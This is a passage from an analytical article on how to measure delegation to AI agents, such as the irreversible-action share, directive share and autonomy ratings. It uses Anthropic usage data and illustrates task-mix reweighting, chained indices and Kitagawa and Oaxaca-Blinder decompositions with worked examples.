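A calculation with invented rates shows why that could be wrong. Suppose that 10% of office actions are irreversible, compared with 0.5% of coding actions and 2% of the actions that lost ground, and that tool calls shifted in the same way as transcripts. The growth in office actions adds 0.03 × (10 − 2), or 0.24 percentage points, and the growth in coding actions subtracts 0.02 × (2 − 0.5), or 0.03 points. The total rises by 0.21 points, about a quarter of the 0.8% that Anthropic measured.

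The real effect could be much smaller, because office work isn't necessarily irreversible. The "office and administrative" category includes agents that send invoices to outsiders all day as well as agents that sort incoming documents and may never contact an outsider. A company that wants to predict its share of irreversible actions therefore needs to know which tools these customers connect.

API use also became more concentrated. The ten most common tasks made up 32% of API records in November, up from 28% in August, and correcting errors in software alone accounted for about one in ten. The larger a task's share of the records, the more a small change in how agents do it can affect the total. For example, if agents began installing their bug fixes on live systems as well as writing them, about a tenth of the records could change.

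### Weekends and tax deadlines

Some changes in the mix of uses reverse within days. In data from the spring of 2026, Anthropic found that personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. Cowork is a product for longer tasks that Claude carries out with its own tools. Personal use also rose on weekends in Claude Code and the API, but from a lower share. On weekends, people used Claude Code less for work such as debugging and data storage, and more for games and automated trading strategies.

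A daily chart of a delegation metric can therefore rise and fall every week without any trend. Suppose email makes up 2.5% of actions in the example log on weekdays and 1% on weekends. The irreversible-action share would then be 0.99% on weekdays and 0.70% on weekends. Someone who launched a safeguard on a Saturday and looked at the chart on Monday would see the share rise by more than 40%.

Monthly figures are much less sensitive to weekends. May 2026 had ten weekend days and June had eight. If every day had equal traffic and the weekday and weekend figures above held throughout, personal use would differ between the two months by only about 0.8 percentage points. Whole weeks are better still, because each has exactly two weekend days. Earlier editions of the company's Economic Index used seven-day samples.

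Annual events can still skew a seven-day sample. On April 14, the day before the US income tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on April 15 and dropped sharply on April 16. A seven-day sample that included the deadline would differ from one taken two weeks later, even with the same users.

In these conversations, people probably asked mostly for advice, which doesn't file anything. An agent that submits tax returns would take many more irreversible actions around the deadline. If submissions were 0.1% of calls in May and eight times as common at the deadline, and each counted as irreversible, the irreversible share of calls would rise by about 0.7 percentage points for two days and then fall back. Comparing April with the previous April would account for this seasonal peak, but only if the product and its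 customers hadn't changed much in between, and with AI agents both can change a lot in a year.

### OpenClaw and the effect of a popular agent

A popular app can bring in many new users who all use an agent in a similar way. OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent that the 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* tried, is an open-source program that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It came out in November 2025, and by August 2026 it had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. Few projects attract so many stars so soon, although a star is a bookmark and doesn't show that someone ran the program.

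Ma and colleagues searched Reddit for OpenClaw and its two earlier names and collected 1,100,308 posts and comments from January 31 to April 26, 2026. An AI model screened these for first-hand experiences and kept 187,479. The final analysis used 73,093, which the model sorted by what the writer valued, which part of the agent they discussed, whether the agent met their expectations, and what happened as a result.

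The posts show what people cared about, and only indirectly what they delegated. Writers paid unusual attention to what a job cost, what the agent could access, what it recorded and when it had to ask for permission. Of the posts that described what the agent had accomplished, 67.7% described the value at stake as met, compared with only 10.7% of those that described exposure to risk. People are more likely to write about a risk when it has alarmed them, so the lower figure doesn't mean that nine out of ten risky jobs went badly. Nobody counted the actions behind the posts, so they can't be used to calculate the share of actions that were irreversible.

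Ma and colleagues note that after a single instruction, such an agent can edit files, spend money and contact outside services before the user sees any result. If its users connect it to a model company's API, the company's telemetry includes these actions along with those of existing customers. One might then expect the share of irreversible actions to rise.

But the irreversible share could also fall. Suppose that a popular agent reaches 10% of all calls. If one in ten of its calls sends a message, the formula gives 0.8% + 0.1 × (10% − 0.8%), or about 1.7%. If instead the agent checks every few minutes whether anything needs attention, and sends one message for every 200 checks, its irreversible share is 0.5% and the overall share falls slightly, to 0.77%. The number of irreversible actions still rises by about 7%, because the new agent's messages are added to the other customers' irreversible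 actions.

Anthropic's February sample included one group of frequent, automated status checks, with an average risk of 1.1 out of 10. A company needs to separate a popular agent's calls from the rest to know which effect the agent has had.

The agent may be fairly easy to recognize in the data. In August 2026, Anthropic described a test in which outside privacy experts examined summaries of Claude conversations. They couldn't identify any users, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the summary had kept distinctive phrases from the project's design. For future releases, Anthropic plans to require more users per group and remove such phrases. This should protect privacy better but make it harder for outside researchers to tell when one popular tool has caused a change in the numbers.

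## The share of whole tasks handed to Claude, reweighted to a fixed task mix

Anthropic also measures delegation on Claude.ai, where it counts conversations instead of tool calls. For each edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, a Claude model sorts a sample of conversations by how the user and Claude divided the work. A conversation is directive if the user hands over a whole task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. It is a feedback loop if the user hands over the task but responds to the result, for instance by asking for a more casual version of an email. Anthropic groups these two patterns as automation. More collaborative conversations, such as those in which the user works through a task with Claude over several turns or asks it to explain something, count as augmentation.

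The directive share rose quickly in 2025 and then lost more than half of its gain:

| | Directive | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

In September 2025, Appel and colleagues summarized the rise as users "entrusting Claude with more autonomy", but offered several possible explanations. Better models may get a task right the first time, leaving users less to correct. Users may have become more confident about handing over whole tasks, or the user base may have changed.

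When the share fell, Appel and colleagues suggested that new features might have encouraged people to work with Claude over several turns. Claude could now create files, remember earlier conversations and follow saved instructions called Skills. They concluded that the upward trend was real but slower than the August figure had suggested. But according to Anthropic, most of the November conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than any available in August. If better models were enough to make people more directive, the share should have kept rising.

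Some delegation may also have moved to other products. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) describes coding work moving from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated use through the API, largely in Claude Code. If the programmers who already handed over whole jobs were the first to switch, the directive share on Claude.ai would fall even though they were delegating as much as before.

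The series is hard to extend past November. Augmentation increased slightly in February 2026, to 53% according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Automation as a whole therefore can't have changed much, although the split between directive conversations and feedback loops could have. For the latest update of the index, in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the seven-day samples with continuous sampling and combined chat with Cowork, so a new directive share wouldn't be fully comparable with the old ones.

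### The labelling model

The switch from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 as the labelling model also affects this series, and Anthropic switched again, to Sonnet 4.5, for the November conversations. Appel and colleagues measured the effect of the first switch by labelling the August conversations with both models. Sonnet 4 classified 49% of them as automation and Sonnet 3.7 classified 45%, a four-point difference that came entirely from the labelling.

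Directive conversations still rose significantly when the older model labelled them, so the rise isn't just an artifact of the new labelling model. But the new model may have produced half of the apparent eight-point rise in automation from 41% in January. If the January labels are comparable with Sonnet 3.7's, automation rose by only four points.

The fall in automation between August and November may also reflect a change in the model used to classify conversations. Automation fell by four points, as much as it had moved with the earlier change of model. Appel and colleagues note that different models can classify conversations differently but that the effects tend to be modest. Even a modest effect would be enough to explain a four-point fall.

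The directive share may be especially sensitive to a change in the model that labels conversations. Subtracting it from automation leaves about 14% for feedback loops in January, 10% in August and 13% in November. A fall in feedback loops therefore offset a third of the directive rise, and a rise in them offset almost half of the later directive fall. The difference between "little back-and-forth" and "some feedback" is small, and a new model could easily label borderline conversations differently. To separate this effect from real changes in use, a company can label a sample with both the old and new models whenever it switches, and publish both results.

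### Why a rise in every occupation can still come from new users

Appel and colleagues also checked whether the task mix had caused the rise. The shift toward directive conversations appeared across a wide range of occupational categories, which they took as evidence of a real change in how people use Claude. They also say that a changed user base could explain the shift. The two statements are compatible because a check on tasks can't rule out a change in who is doing them.

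Suppose that half of all conversations are about coding and half are about teaching, in both periods. Newer users are 20 points more directive than long-standing users in both kinds of work, and nobody's habits change. But newer users go from 20% to 80% of the conversations in each category:

| | Directive rate, long-standing users | Directive rate, newer users | Everyone, first period | Everyone, second period |
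|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 28% | 48% | 32% | 44% |
| Teaching | 18% | 38% | 22% | 34% |
| Both | 23% | 43% | 27% | 39% |

These invented rates reproduce the real increase from 27% to 39%. The share rises by 12 points in each category, the task mix stays the same, and no individual becomes more willing to delegate.

The published occupational shares support the claim that task mix wasn't the main cause. Between January and August, for example, education grew from 9.3% to 12.7% of conversations, while business and finance shrank from 5.9% to 3.1%. Adding up the losses among the eight largest occupational groups, and treating all the smaller ones as a single group, we find that about 9% of conversations moved between groups. If the growing groups were 20 points more directive than the shrinking ones, this shift would raise the overall directive share by 1.8 points. Even in the impossible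 case where every conversation in the growing groups was directive and none in the shrinking groups was, the share would rise by only nine points.

The mix also changed within coding. Creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of all conversations, and debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. If people tend to hand over new programs whole but debug step by step, this shift would raise the directive rate for coding even if they delegated each kind of task as before. But if new code was 30 percentage points more directive than the work it displaced, the overall directive share would rise by only about 1.4 points.

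Later evidence gives some support to the explanation based on users. In February 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, and found the long-standing users much less likely to be directive. This contradicted Anthropic's earlier guess that experienced users would automate more. However, the comparison doesn't account for differences in the two groups' tasks, which can matter a lot. For example, long-standing users had a success rate about five percentage points higher, but the gap shrank to about three when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task.

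A changed user base probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The rise in the example required a 20-point gap in behavior and a jump from 20% to 80% in newer users' share of conversations. But Claude's user base was growing quickly throughout, so newer users presumably made up a large part of it in January as well as in August. When a wave of more casual users signed up around February 2026, augmentation went up slightly, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

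### Reweighting the example log

The bound on the mix effect is crude. An analyst who has the directive rate for each task can do better by asking what the August share would have been if people had brought Claude the same mix of tasks as in January. The result is called a fixed-mix share. With w_k for the task mix in the base period and r_k′ for the current within-task rates, it is

fixed-mix share = Σ_k w_k r_k′

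We can calculate it for the example log, in which email grows from 2% to 6% of actions while the irreversible rate falls in both tasks. First we take the base month's mix, which is 98% coding and 2% email. Then we take the second month's rates, 0.4% for coding and 18% for email. Finally we multiply each rate by its weight and add the results:

0.98 × 0.4% + 0.02 × 18% = 0.39% + 0.36% = 0.75%

The first month's share was 0.89%, so the share falls once we hold the mix fixed. We could also use the second month's mix for both months. The first month's share then becomes 1.67%, compared with an actual 1.46% in the second month:

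| | First month's rates | Second month's rates |
|---|---|---|
| First month's mix | 0.89% | 0.75% |
| Second month's mix | 1.67% | 1.46% |

The raw share shows a large rise, from the top left figure to the bottom right, but the share falls within each row, where the mix is held fixed. The next section, on decomposition, uses all four figures to divide the rise between mix and rates.

Giving each action a weight produces the same result. Coding actions in the second month get a weight of 0.98/0.94, or about 1.04, and email actions get 0.02/0.06, or one third. The 376 irreversible coding actions then count as 392 and the 1,080 irreversible emails count as 360, for a total of 752 out of 100,000, which is 0.75% again. The analyst can reuse the same weights for any other metric from the same log, such as average session length.

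An outside researcher could do much the same with the directive share, since Anthropic publishes usage by task along with how often each collaboration pattern occurs. However, Anthropic withholds small cells for privacy. Appel and colleagues set these missing values to zero in one of their charts, but a researcher who did the same when reweighting would make rare tasks look less directive than they are.

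### Choosing the base period

Both rows of the table show a fall because both rates fell. When rates move in opposite directions, whether the total rises or falls can depend on which month's mix is used as the base. Suppose the irreversible rate of coding actions rises from 0.5% to 0.8% while that of email falls from 20% to 12%. The overall irreversible share rises from 0.89% to 1.02% with the first month's mix, but falls from 1.67% to 1.47% with the second month's. Both results are correct, and they differ because the two mixes contain different proportions of coding and email.

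To estimate current exposure to harm, a safety team would do better to use the current task mix, because it describes the work agents are doing now. To track a safeguard's effect over many months, the team would usually use the mix from a period before the launch, when the safeguard couldn't yet have influenced which tasks people chose. The base period should also be fairly typical, because a week with a tax deadline or a long holiday would give some tasks far too much or too little weight in every later figure. Publishing the result for two base periods is an easy way to show how much it depends on the choice.

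A task that didn't exist in the base period gets a weight of zero. If a new calendar tool accounts for 1% of actions in the second month and 40% of its actions are irreversible, it adds about 0.4 percentage points to the raw share of irreversible actions and nothing to the fixed-mix share. Near-zero weights cause a similar problem. Developing new software applications rose from 0.06% to 0.6% of Claude.ai conversations between January and August 2025, so January weights would give it a tenth of its August weight. An analyst should report such tasks separately, because the fixed-mix share will leave out most or all of the risks of the newest tasks.

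When a task disappears, it has no current rate to multiply by its old weight. The analyst has to either drop the task and scale up the remaining weights or assume that its last known rate still applies.

### Chained indices

A chained index deals with new tasks by updating the base mix every month. The analyst compares February with January using January's mix, then March with February using February's mix, and multiplies the ratios. Each comparison includes only the tasks present in both months, so a new task enters the index one month after it first appears. Similarly, statisticians often chain price indices because the goods people buy keep changing.

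A chained index can drift. Suppose that in a third month, the example log returns to the mix and rates of the first. The first ratio is 0.752/0.89, or 0.845. The second ratio uses the second month's mix and is 1.67/1.456, or 1.147. Their product is 0.969, so the chained index ends 3% lower than it began, even though the first and third months are identical. The two changes didn't cancel out because email had a small weight when the rates fell and a large one when they rose.

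Drift matters most when the task mix shifts back and forth, as in a daily series with fewer customer emails every weekend. For such series, the analyst should use longer periods and check the chained result against a direct comparison of the first and last months, using only tasks that appear in both.

### Thin cells and fine categories

Each within-task rate needs enough records to be reliable. Suppose an analyst can label only 100 of the second month's email actions and finds that 18 are irreversible. The margin of error for that rate is about 7.5 percentage points either way. At the 2% weight, this becomes 0.15 points in the fixed-mix share, slightly more than the whole fall from 0.89% to 0.75%. With the second month's mix, the weight is 6% and the margin of error is three times as large. The analyst should therefore label more actions from tasks with a large weight and few records, instead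 of sampling all tasks at the same rate.

The Economic Index sorts conversations into more than 3,000 work tasks, many of them rare. In August 2025, the least common 80% of tasks made up only 12.7% of conversations, an average of roughly 50 conversations per task in a sample of a million. A directive rate based on 50 conversations can easily be off by 13 points. These errors mostly cancel out in the total, but they make conclusions about a single rare task unreliable. The usual remedy is to merge rare tasks into broader categories.

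When task categories are broad, the mix of tasks can change within a category, and reweighting doesn't correct for that. For example, reweighting removes the effect of a shift from debugging to writing new programs only if the analyst puts the two in separate categories.

Appel and colleagues suggest that models may have become reliable enough for people to spend less time fixing problems and more time creating things in a single exchange. It isn't obvious that reweighting should remove this shift. Someone who used to ask for help with a bug and now asks for a finished program has started to delegate more, and very fine task categories would hide this. A category such as "asks for a complete report" is almost a definition of directive use, so its directive rate would always be close to 100%, and any growth in the category would look like a mix effect. The categories should therefore describe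 the subject of the work, such as accounting or web design, and not how much of it the user hands over.

### Reweighting users

Analysts can reweight users in the same way, which survey researchers call post-stratification. If a poll reaches too few young people, researchers give each young respondent more weight so that the age groups match the census. For a delegation metric, analysts weight the later period to match the earlier period's mix of users. In the example with coding and teaching, newer users had 20% of the conversations in the first period and 80% in the second. Each of their second-period conversations gets a weight of one quarter, while a long-standing user's conversation gets a weight of four. The reweighted directive share is 27%, so the apparent rise disappears.

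Extreme weights make the result less precise. In this example, 100 conversations carry about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones, because the result relies heavily on the 20 conversations from long-standing users.

Post-stratification becomes impractical when there are many characteristics to match. Five bands for how long people have used the product, four subscription plans, 100 countries and 20 occupations make 40,000 combinations, most of them nearly empty. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) developed a method that avoids this problem. They used it to estimate what the distribution of American wages in 1988 would have been if workers had still had the characteristics of workers in 1979. They estimated how likely a worker with given characteristics was to come from one year or the other, and converted that probability into a weight.

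To apply this to a usage log, the analyst pools the records from both periods and fits a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts which period each record came from. Let p(x) be the predicted probability that a record with characteristics x came from the first period, and let n₁ and n₂ be the number of records in the two periods. Each second-period record gets the weight

p(x) / (1 − p(x)) × n₂ / n₁

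The method gives more weight to records that look typical of the first period and less to records that look new. If the only characteristic is the type of task, the result is the same as before. The example log has 98,000 coding actions in the first month and 94,000 in the second, so p is 98/192 for coding, and the weight is 98/94, or about 1.04.

The weights apply to the whole distribution, not just the average. A safety team could use them to estimate whether the longest 1% of unsupervised sessions would have grown longer with last year's users. But the method works only if both periods contain the same kinds of users. A kind of user who appears only in the second period gets a weight of zero, and one who has almost vanished by then gets a very large weight. The method also corrects only for characteristics that the company records. Two programmers with the same plan, country and sign-up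 date can have very different attitudes to risk. If bolder users make up a larger share of the second period, the difference will look like changed behavior even after reweighting.

### Comparing countries with different task mixes

The same problem arises when an analyst compares places instead of months. In August 2025, coding made up more than half of Claude.ai usage in India but about a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues wanted to know whether people in countries with less Claude usage delegate more or just use Claude for different tasks.

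The usage index divides a country's share of all Claude.ai conversations by its share of the world's working-age population. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal. The United States scored 3.62, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

Then they calculated how much automation each country's task mix would lead us to expect. For each task, they multiplied its share of the country's conversations by the worldwide automation rate for that task, and added up the results:

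expected automation = Σ_k (country's share of task k) × (worldwide automation rate for task k)

This method differs from a fixed-mix share, which would combine the country's own rates with a common mix. Bickel and colleagues used the same method at Berkeley, applying each department's overall admission rate to the women who had applied there. The method suits small countries because it doesn't need a separate automation rate for every task in every country. The analysis included countries with as few as 200 conversations, too few to estimate thousands of rates.

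Next, they used regression to adjust each country's actual automation share and usage index for its expected share. Countries with more usage than their task mix predicts tended to have less automation than it predicts. Each additional point on the usage index went with about 3.1 percentage points less automation, and differences in usage accounted for 39% of the remaining variation in automation. If two countries had task mixes that predict the same automation share, but their usage differed as much as that of India and the United States, the country with more usage would be expected to have an automation share about ten points lower.

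Task mix therefore doesn't explain the pattern, but differences between the people using Claude in each country might. Appel and colleagues speculate that culture or economic conditions affect it, or that early adopters everywhere tend to automate more. Anthropic's later finding that long-standing users are less directive counts against the early-adopter explanation, but that finding pools all users and doesn't isolate countries where Claude is still rare. Income could also explain the pattern, since usage per person rises strongly with a country's income.

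A few unusual accounts can also distort a regional figure. Utah had the second-highest usage per person in the United States, after Washington, DC, and a much higher directive share than average. A notable part of its traffic seemed to come from coordinated abuse, though Appel and colleagues ran checks and believe it didn't drive their results. In the November data, they left the Seychelles and Wyoming out of their geographic analyses because so much of the traffic there was abusive. They again found less automation in countries with higher usage, but no significant relationship across American states, where incomes and uses may vary too little to reveal one.

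## The autonomy gap between Claude Code and chat, split into task mix and behaviour

Reweighting shows what a metric would be under a different task mix. A decomposition uses the same figures to divide the difference between two averages into a mix effect and a rate effect. In June 2026, Anthropic used a decomposition to compare Claude Code with chat and Cowork.

The comparison uses one of several measures that Anthropic introduced in January 2026, a rating of how much Claude decides on its own. A Claude model rates each conversation from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy). Translations and calculations score low because the request leaves little to decide. Apps, games and presentations score high because there are many acceptable ways to make them.

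On average, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on autonomy than chat and Cowork conversations. A second classifier sorted the conversations by their main output, such as an explanation, a document or a script. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap, or roughly 0.25 points, to people delegating more in Claude Code for the same type of output. The remaining 0.12 points or so reflect the different mix of outputs.

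Blog posts and articles are the clearest example. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Anthropic describes the requests as similar. People could have edited the file themselves without telling Claude, so the single prompt doesn't prove that they published the first draft unread.

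Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of the 31 output types that Anthropic compared. For scripts and code snippets, the difference was 0.53 points. But different people may use the two products, and comparing the same types of output doesn't correct for that.

### The same-model check

Claude Code users also tend to use stronger models. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic therefore compared conversations that used the same model. Among those on Sonnet, a less capable line, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

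The Sonnet comparison leaves a gap of 0.26 points after removing differences in the model, which is very close to the 0.25 points left after removing differences in what Claude produced. The Sonnet comparison seems to cover all outputs, in which case some of its gap also comes from the mix of outputs. If that part is again a third, only about 0.17 points would remain after both adjustments.

If the gap between the products is 0.26 points on every model, the other 0.11 points of the overall gap must come from Claude Code's greater use of Opus. Opus's share of conversations is 44 percentage points higher in Claude Code than in chat, so Opus conversations would have to score 0.25 points above the rest on the same product (0.44 × 0.25 = 0.11). Even if they do, the model might not be the cause, because people may choose Opus for more open-ended jobs.

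### Kitagawa's decomposition

Demographer Evelyn Kitagawa's 1955 paper "Components of a Difference Between Two Rates" set out the standard way to split such a difference. For example, a city can have a higher death rate than its neighbor because its residents are older, or because residents of the same age are more likely to die.

For a usage log, each task contributes w × r to the total, where w is its share of all actions and r is its rate. If these become w′ and r′ in the second month, the task's contribution changes by

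w′r′ − wr = (w′ − w) × (r + r′)/2 + (r′ − r) × (w + w′)/2

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the terms in w′r and wr′ cancel. Adding up all the tasks gives

S′ − S = Σ_k (w_k′ − w_k) × (r_k + r_k′)/2 + Σ_k (r_k′ − r_k) × (w_k + w_k′)/2

The first sum, the mix effect, multiplies each task's change in share by its average rate over the two months. The second sum, the rate effect, multiplies each task's change in rate by its average share. Together they equal the whole difference.

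In the example log, email grows from 2% to 6% of actions while both irreversible rates fall. The effects in this table are in percentage points:

| | Change in share of actions | Average rate | Mix effect | Change in rate | Average share of actions | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −4 | 0.45% | −0.018 | −0.1 | 96% | −0.096 |
| Email | +4 | 19% | +0.760 | −2 | 4% | −0.080 |
| Total | | | +0.742 | | | −0.176 |

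The share of irreversible actions rose by 0.566 percentage points, from 0.89% to 1.456%. The change in mix alone would have raised it more, but lower rates offset almost a quarter of the mix effect. A safety team can report both the rise in the total and the fall in the separate rates.

The totals in the table are more meaningful than the mix effects of single tasks. If coding had grown instead of shrinking, its mix effect would have been positive, even though growth in coding lowers the overall share. Analysts can avoid this by subtracting the average of the two monthly totals, 1.173%, from each task's average rate. Coding then contributes +0.029 points and email +0.713. The sum is still 0.742 because the tasks' gains and losses in share cancel out.

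### The interaction term and the order of substitution

The sizes of the mix and rate effects depend on which is changed first, and Kitagawa's method averages the results of the two orders. Changing the mix first raises the share from 0.89% to 1.67%, a mix effect of +0.780 points. Changing the rates then lowers it to 1.456%, a rate effect of −0.214 points. If the rates change first, the share falls from 0.89% to 0.752%, a rate effect of −0.138 points, and the new mix then raises it to 1.456%, a mix effect of +0.704 points.

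The results differ because part of the change requires both the mix and the rates to move. We can picture a task's contribution as a rectangle, with its share of actions as the width and its rate as the height. If both grow, the rectangle gains a strip along the side, a strip along the top and a small corner where the two meet. The corner is the interaction term:

interaction = Σ_k (w_k′ − w_k) × (r_k′ − r_k)

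The interaction for email is 0.04 × (−2), or −0.080 points, because the additional emails arrived in a month when the email rate was two points lower. For coding it is +0.004. The total is −0.076, which is the difference between the results from the two orders. Some analysts report the interaction separately, which here gives a mix effect of +0.780, a rate effect of −0.138 and an interaction of −0.076. Kitagawa's formula splits the interaction equally between the mix and rate effects, so her results are the averages of the two orders.

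None of these versions is more correct than the others. In the log, the mix raised the share and the rates lowered it under every version, so the choice hardly matters. It can matter far more when the two mixes differ widely, as they can between two products. Suppose people asked only for scripts and explanations, and the autonomy gap was 0.53 points for scripts (the real figure) and 0.10 for explanations (an invented one). Scripts make up 5% of chat conversations and 50% of Claude Code sessions. The rate effect is then 0.12 points with chat's mix, 0.32 with Claude Code's mix and 0.22 with the average mix. Anthropic's "two thirds" could likewise have been a noticeably different fraction under another version of the method.

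### From tables to regressions

Kitagawa's method needs a rate for every group, so, like post-stratification, it becomes impractical with many characteristics. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently used regression instead, to measure how much of the gap between men's and women's pay came from differences in characteristics such as schooling, and how much from differences in what employers paid for the same characteristics.

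The method fits a separate regression to each group. With a single characteristic x, the regression is y = a + bx. A fitted line of this kind always passes through the group's averages, so each group's average outcome is a plus b times its average x. If primes mark the second group and x̄ is a group's average, the difference in average outcomes is

b_avg × (x̄′ − x̄) + (a′ − a) + x_avg × (b′ − b)

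Here b_avg is the average of the two slopes and x_avg is the average of x̄ and x̄′. The first term is the explained part, which corresponds to the mix effect. The other two terms are the unexplained part, which corresponds to the rate effect. Oaxaca and Blinder used one group's slopes instead of the average, so their split depends on which group's slopes are used, just as the earlier one depended on order.

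Kitagawa's decomposition is the special case in which the characteristics are task labels. In the example log, let x be 1 for an email action and 0 for a coding action, so the average of x is email's share of actions. The regression is 0.5% + 19.5% × x for the first month and 0.4% + 17.6% × x for the second. The explained part is 18.55 × (0.06 − 0.02), or 0.742 points, and the unexplained part is −0.1 + 0.04 × (−1.9), or −0.176 points, both matching the table.

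An analyst shouldn't interpret the two terms of the unexplained part separately, because they depend on how x is coded. They are −0.100 and −0.076 here, but if x is 1 for coding instead of email, they become −2.000 and +1.824, with the same sum of −0.176.

Regression can also hold several characteristics fixed at once. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, does this for another delegation metric, the number of actions each prompt sets off. Claude rated how much users seemed to know about the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A prompt typically set off about five actions in a novice's session and 12 in an expert's, a difference of 140%. When Anthropic held the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the occupation and the model constant, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more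 actions, or about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert.

Much of the raw difference therefore seems to come from experts bringing different work or using different models. But controlling for the value of the task may remove part of the effect of expertise, if people with more expertise hand over bigger jobs because they know how to direct them.

Analysts can also split a gradual relationship, not just a gap between two groups. Anthropic matched work conversations to occupations and found that conversations matched to better-paid occupations used more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The mix of outputs explained about 44% of this relationship. For example, conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many.

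The unexplained part contains whatever the analyst hasn't measured. In wage studies, it may include differences in experience that the data don't record, as well as discrimination. Between Claude Code and chat, it may reflect not only a greater willingness to delegate but also Claude Code's direct access to files, which saves people from pasting in material over several rounds.

### Finer categories can move the gap

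Anthropic describes the larger part of the autonomy gap as more delegation on the same tasks, but the adjustment compares outputs of the same type, which can come from very different tasks. One script might rename a folder of photos, while another might move a company's customer records to a new database.

Suppose Claude's autonomy is 2.5 for short scripts and 3.5 for long ones, in both chat and Claude Code. Long scripts make up 20% of scripts in chat and 73% in Claude Code. The average for scripts is then 2.70 in chat and 3.23 in Claude Code, which matches the real gap of 0.53 points. The decomposition counts this whole gap as a rate effect if all scripts are in one category. If short and long scripts have separate categories, the whole gap is a mix effect, because autonomy for each length is the same in both products.

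These scores are invented, though the blog posts suggest that real behavior differs. Some of the 0.25 points still probably comes from differences in the work within each type of output, because people presumably use Claude Code when a job involves many files or steps.

It would be wrong to assume that finer categories always make the mix effect larger. When the example log is divided further into test systems and live systems, as in the earlier table where all four rates rise, the decomposition changes to this:

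| | Mix effect | Rate effect | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | +0.742 | −0.176 | +0.566 |
| Two tasks, each on two kinds of system | +0.337 | +0.229 | +0.566 |

The rate effect has changed sign, because the finer categories count the move toward test systems as part of the mix.

Very fine categories can also determine the outcome by definition, as a category for complete reports would for the directive share. If analysts sorted actions by tool, and each tool's calls were either always or never irreversible, the rate effect would be zero every month. Analysts should therefore choose the categories before they see the result and report the split at two or three levels of detail.

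### The changing work in Claude Code

The same questions apply to changes in Claude Code use over time. Anthropic sorted sessions sampled from October 2025 to April 2026 into nine kinds of work by main purpose. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Writing documents and analyzing data together grew from about 10% to 20%. The remaining kinds of work together must therefore have fallen by about three percentage points.

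The number of fixing sessions can rise even as their share falls. It fell here only if the total number of sessions grew by less than about 74%, since 33/19 is 1.74. Anthropic also excluded sessions that ran through other companies' code editors or through software development kits, and those in which a user runs a single prompt without a conversation. Much of this use is automated, so if companies set up automatic bug fixing during these months, some of the fixing may have moved out of the sample.

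Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. This is a rough guide to how much people hand over, although a valuable job isn't necessarily a risky one. The average estimate rose by 27%. It rose by 43% for building, 34% for operating and 32% for fixing.

All three of these increases are larger than the overall one, which isn't necessarily Simpson's paradox. The value of the other six kinds of work may have risen more slowly, or sessions may have moved toward kinds of work that are worth less.

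To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know how valuable each kind of work was to begin with. The growth rates don't contain this information. The table gives two sets of invented starting values that both fit the published growth. It sets the average session in October to 100 and assumes that building stayed at 25% of sessions, its average for the whole period:

| | Share of sessions | Value, first case | Value, second case |
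|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing | 33% → 19% | 100 → 132 | 130 → 172 |
| Operating | 14% → 21% | 100 → 134 | 80 → 107 |
| Building | 25% → 25% | 100 → 143 | 105 → 150 |
| Everything else | 28% → 35% | 100 → 109 | 70 → 98 |
| All sessions | | 100 → 127 | 100 → 127 |

In the first case, all kinds of work start out equally valuable and the other six rise in value by only 9%. Kitagawa's formula gives a rate effect of about +28 and a mix effect of about −1. In the second case, fixing is worth the most and the other six rise by 40%, so the rate effect is about +36 and the mix effect about −9. The 27% is therefore close to the growth in the value of similar work in the first case, but well below it in the second.

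The change in mix can't have produced the whole rise, because the value also rose within building, operating and fixing, and Anthropic says it rose in almost every kind of work. The mix effect could still be positive, but only if the value grew much less in the other six kinds than in the three with published figures.

Errors in the estimated prices affect the two parts differently. Anthropic warns that the estimates are coarse and relies on them mainly for relative comparisons. If the method always priced fixing at twice its true value, the 32% growth in fixing would still be correct, because the error cancels when we divide April's value by October's. The mix effect would be wrong, since it depends on the value of fixing relative to the work that replaced it.

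Even these growth rates may partly reflect a change in mix. The value of building could have risen 43% because people handed over larger projects of the same type, because they built fewer small scripts and more complete applications, or because different people were doing the building.

The growth in operating probably matters most for the irreversible-action share, because deploying software can affect outsiders immediately. Suppose 3% of actions in operating sessions are irreversible, compared with 0.5% in fixing sessions, and both kinds of session contain the same number of actions. Moving seven percentage points of sessions from fixing to operating would then add 0.07 × 2.5, or about 0.18 points, to the share, even if people were equally careful in both. If operating sessions contained twice as many actions as other sessions, and all other work had fixing's 0.5% rate, operating would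 grow from about 25% to 35% of actions and add about 0.25 points.

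## Claude Code's growing user base and comparisons of users with themselves

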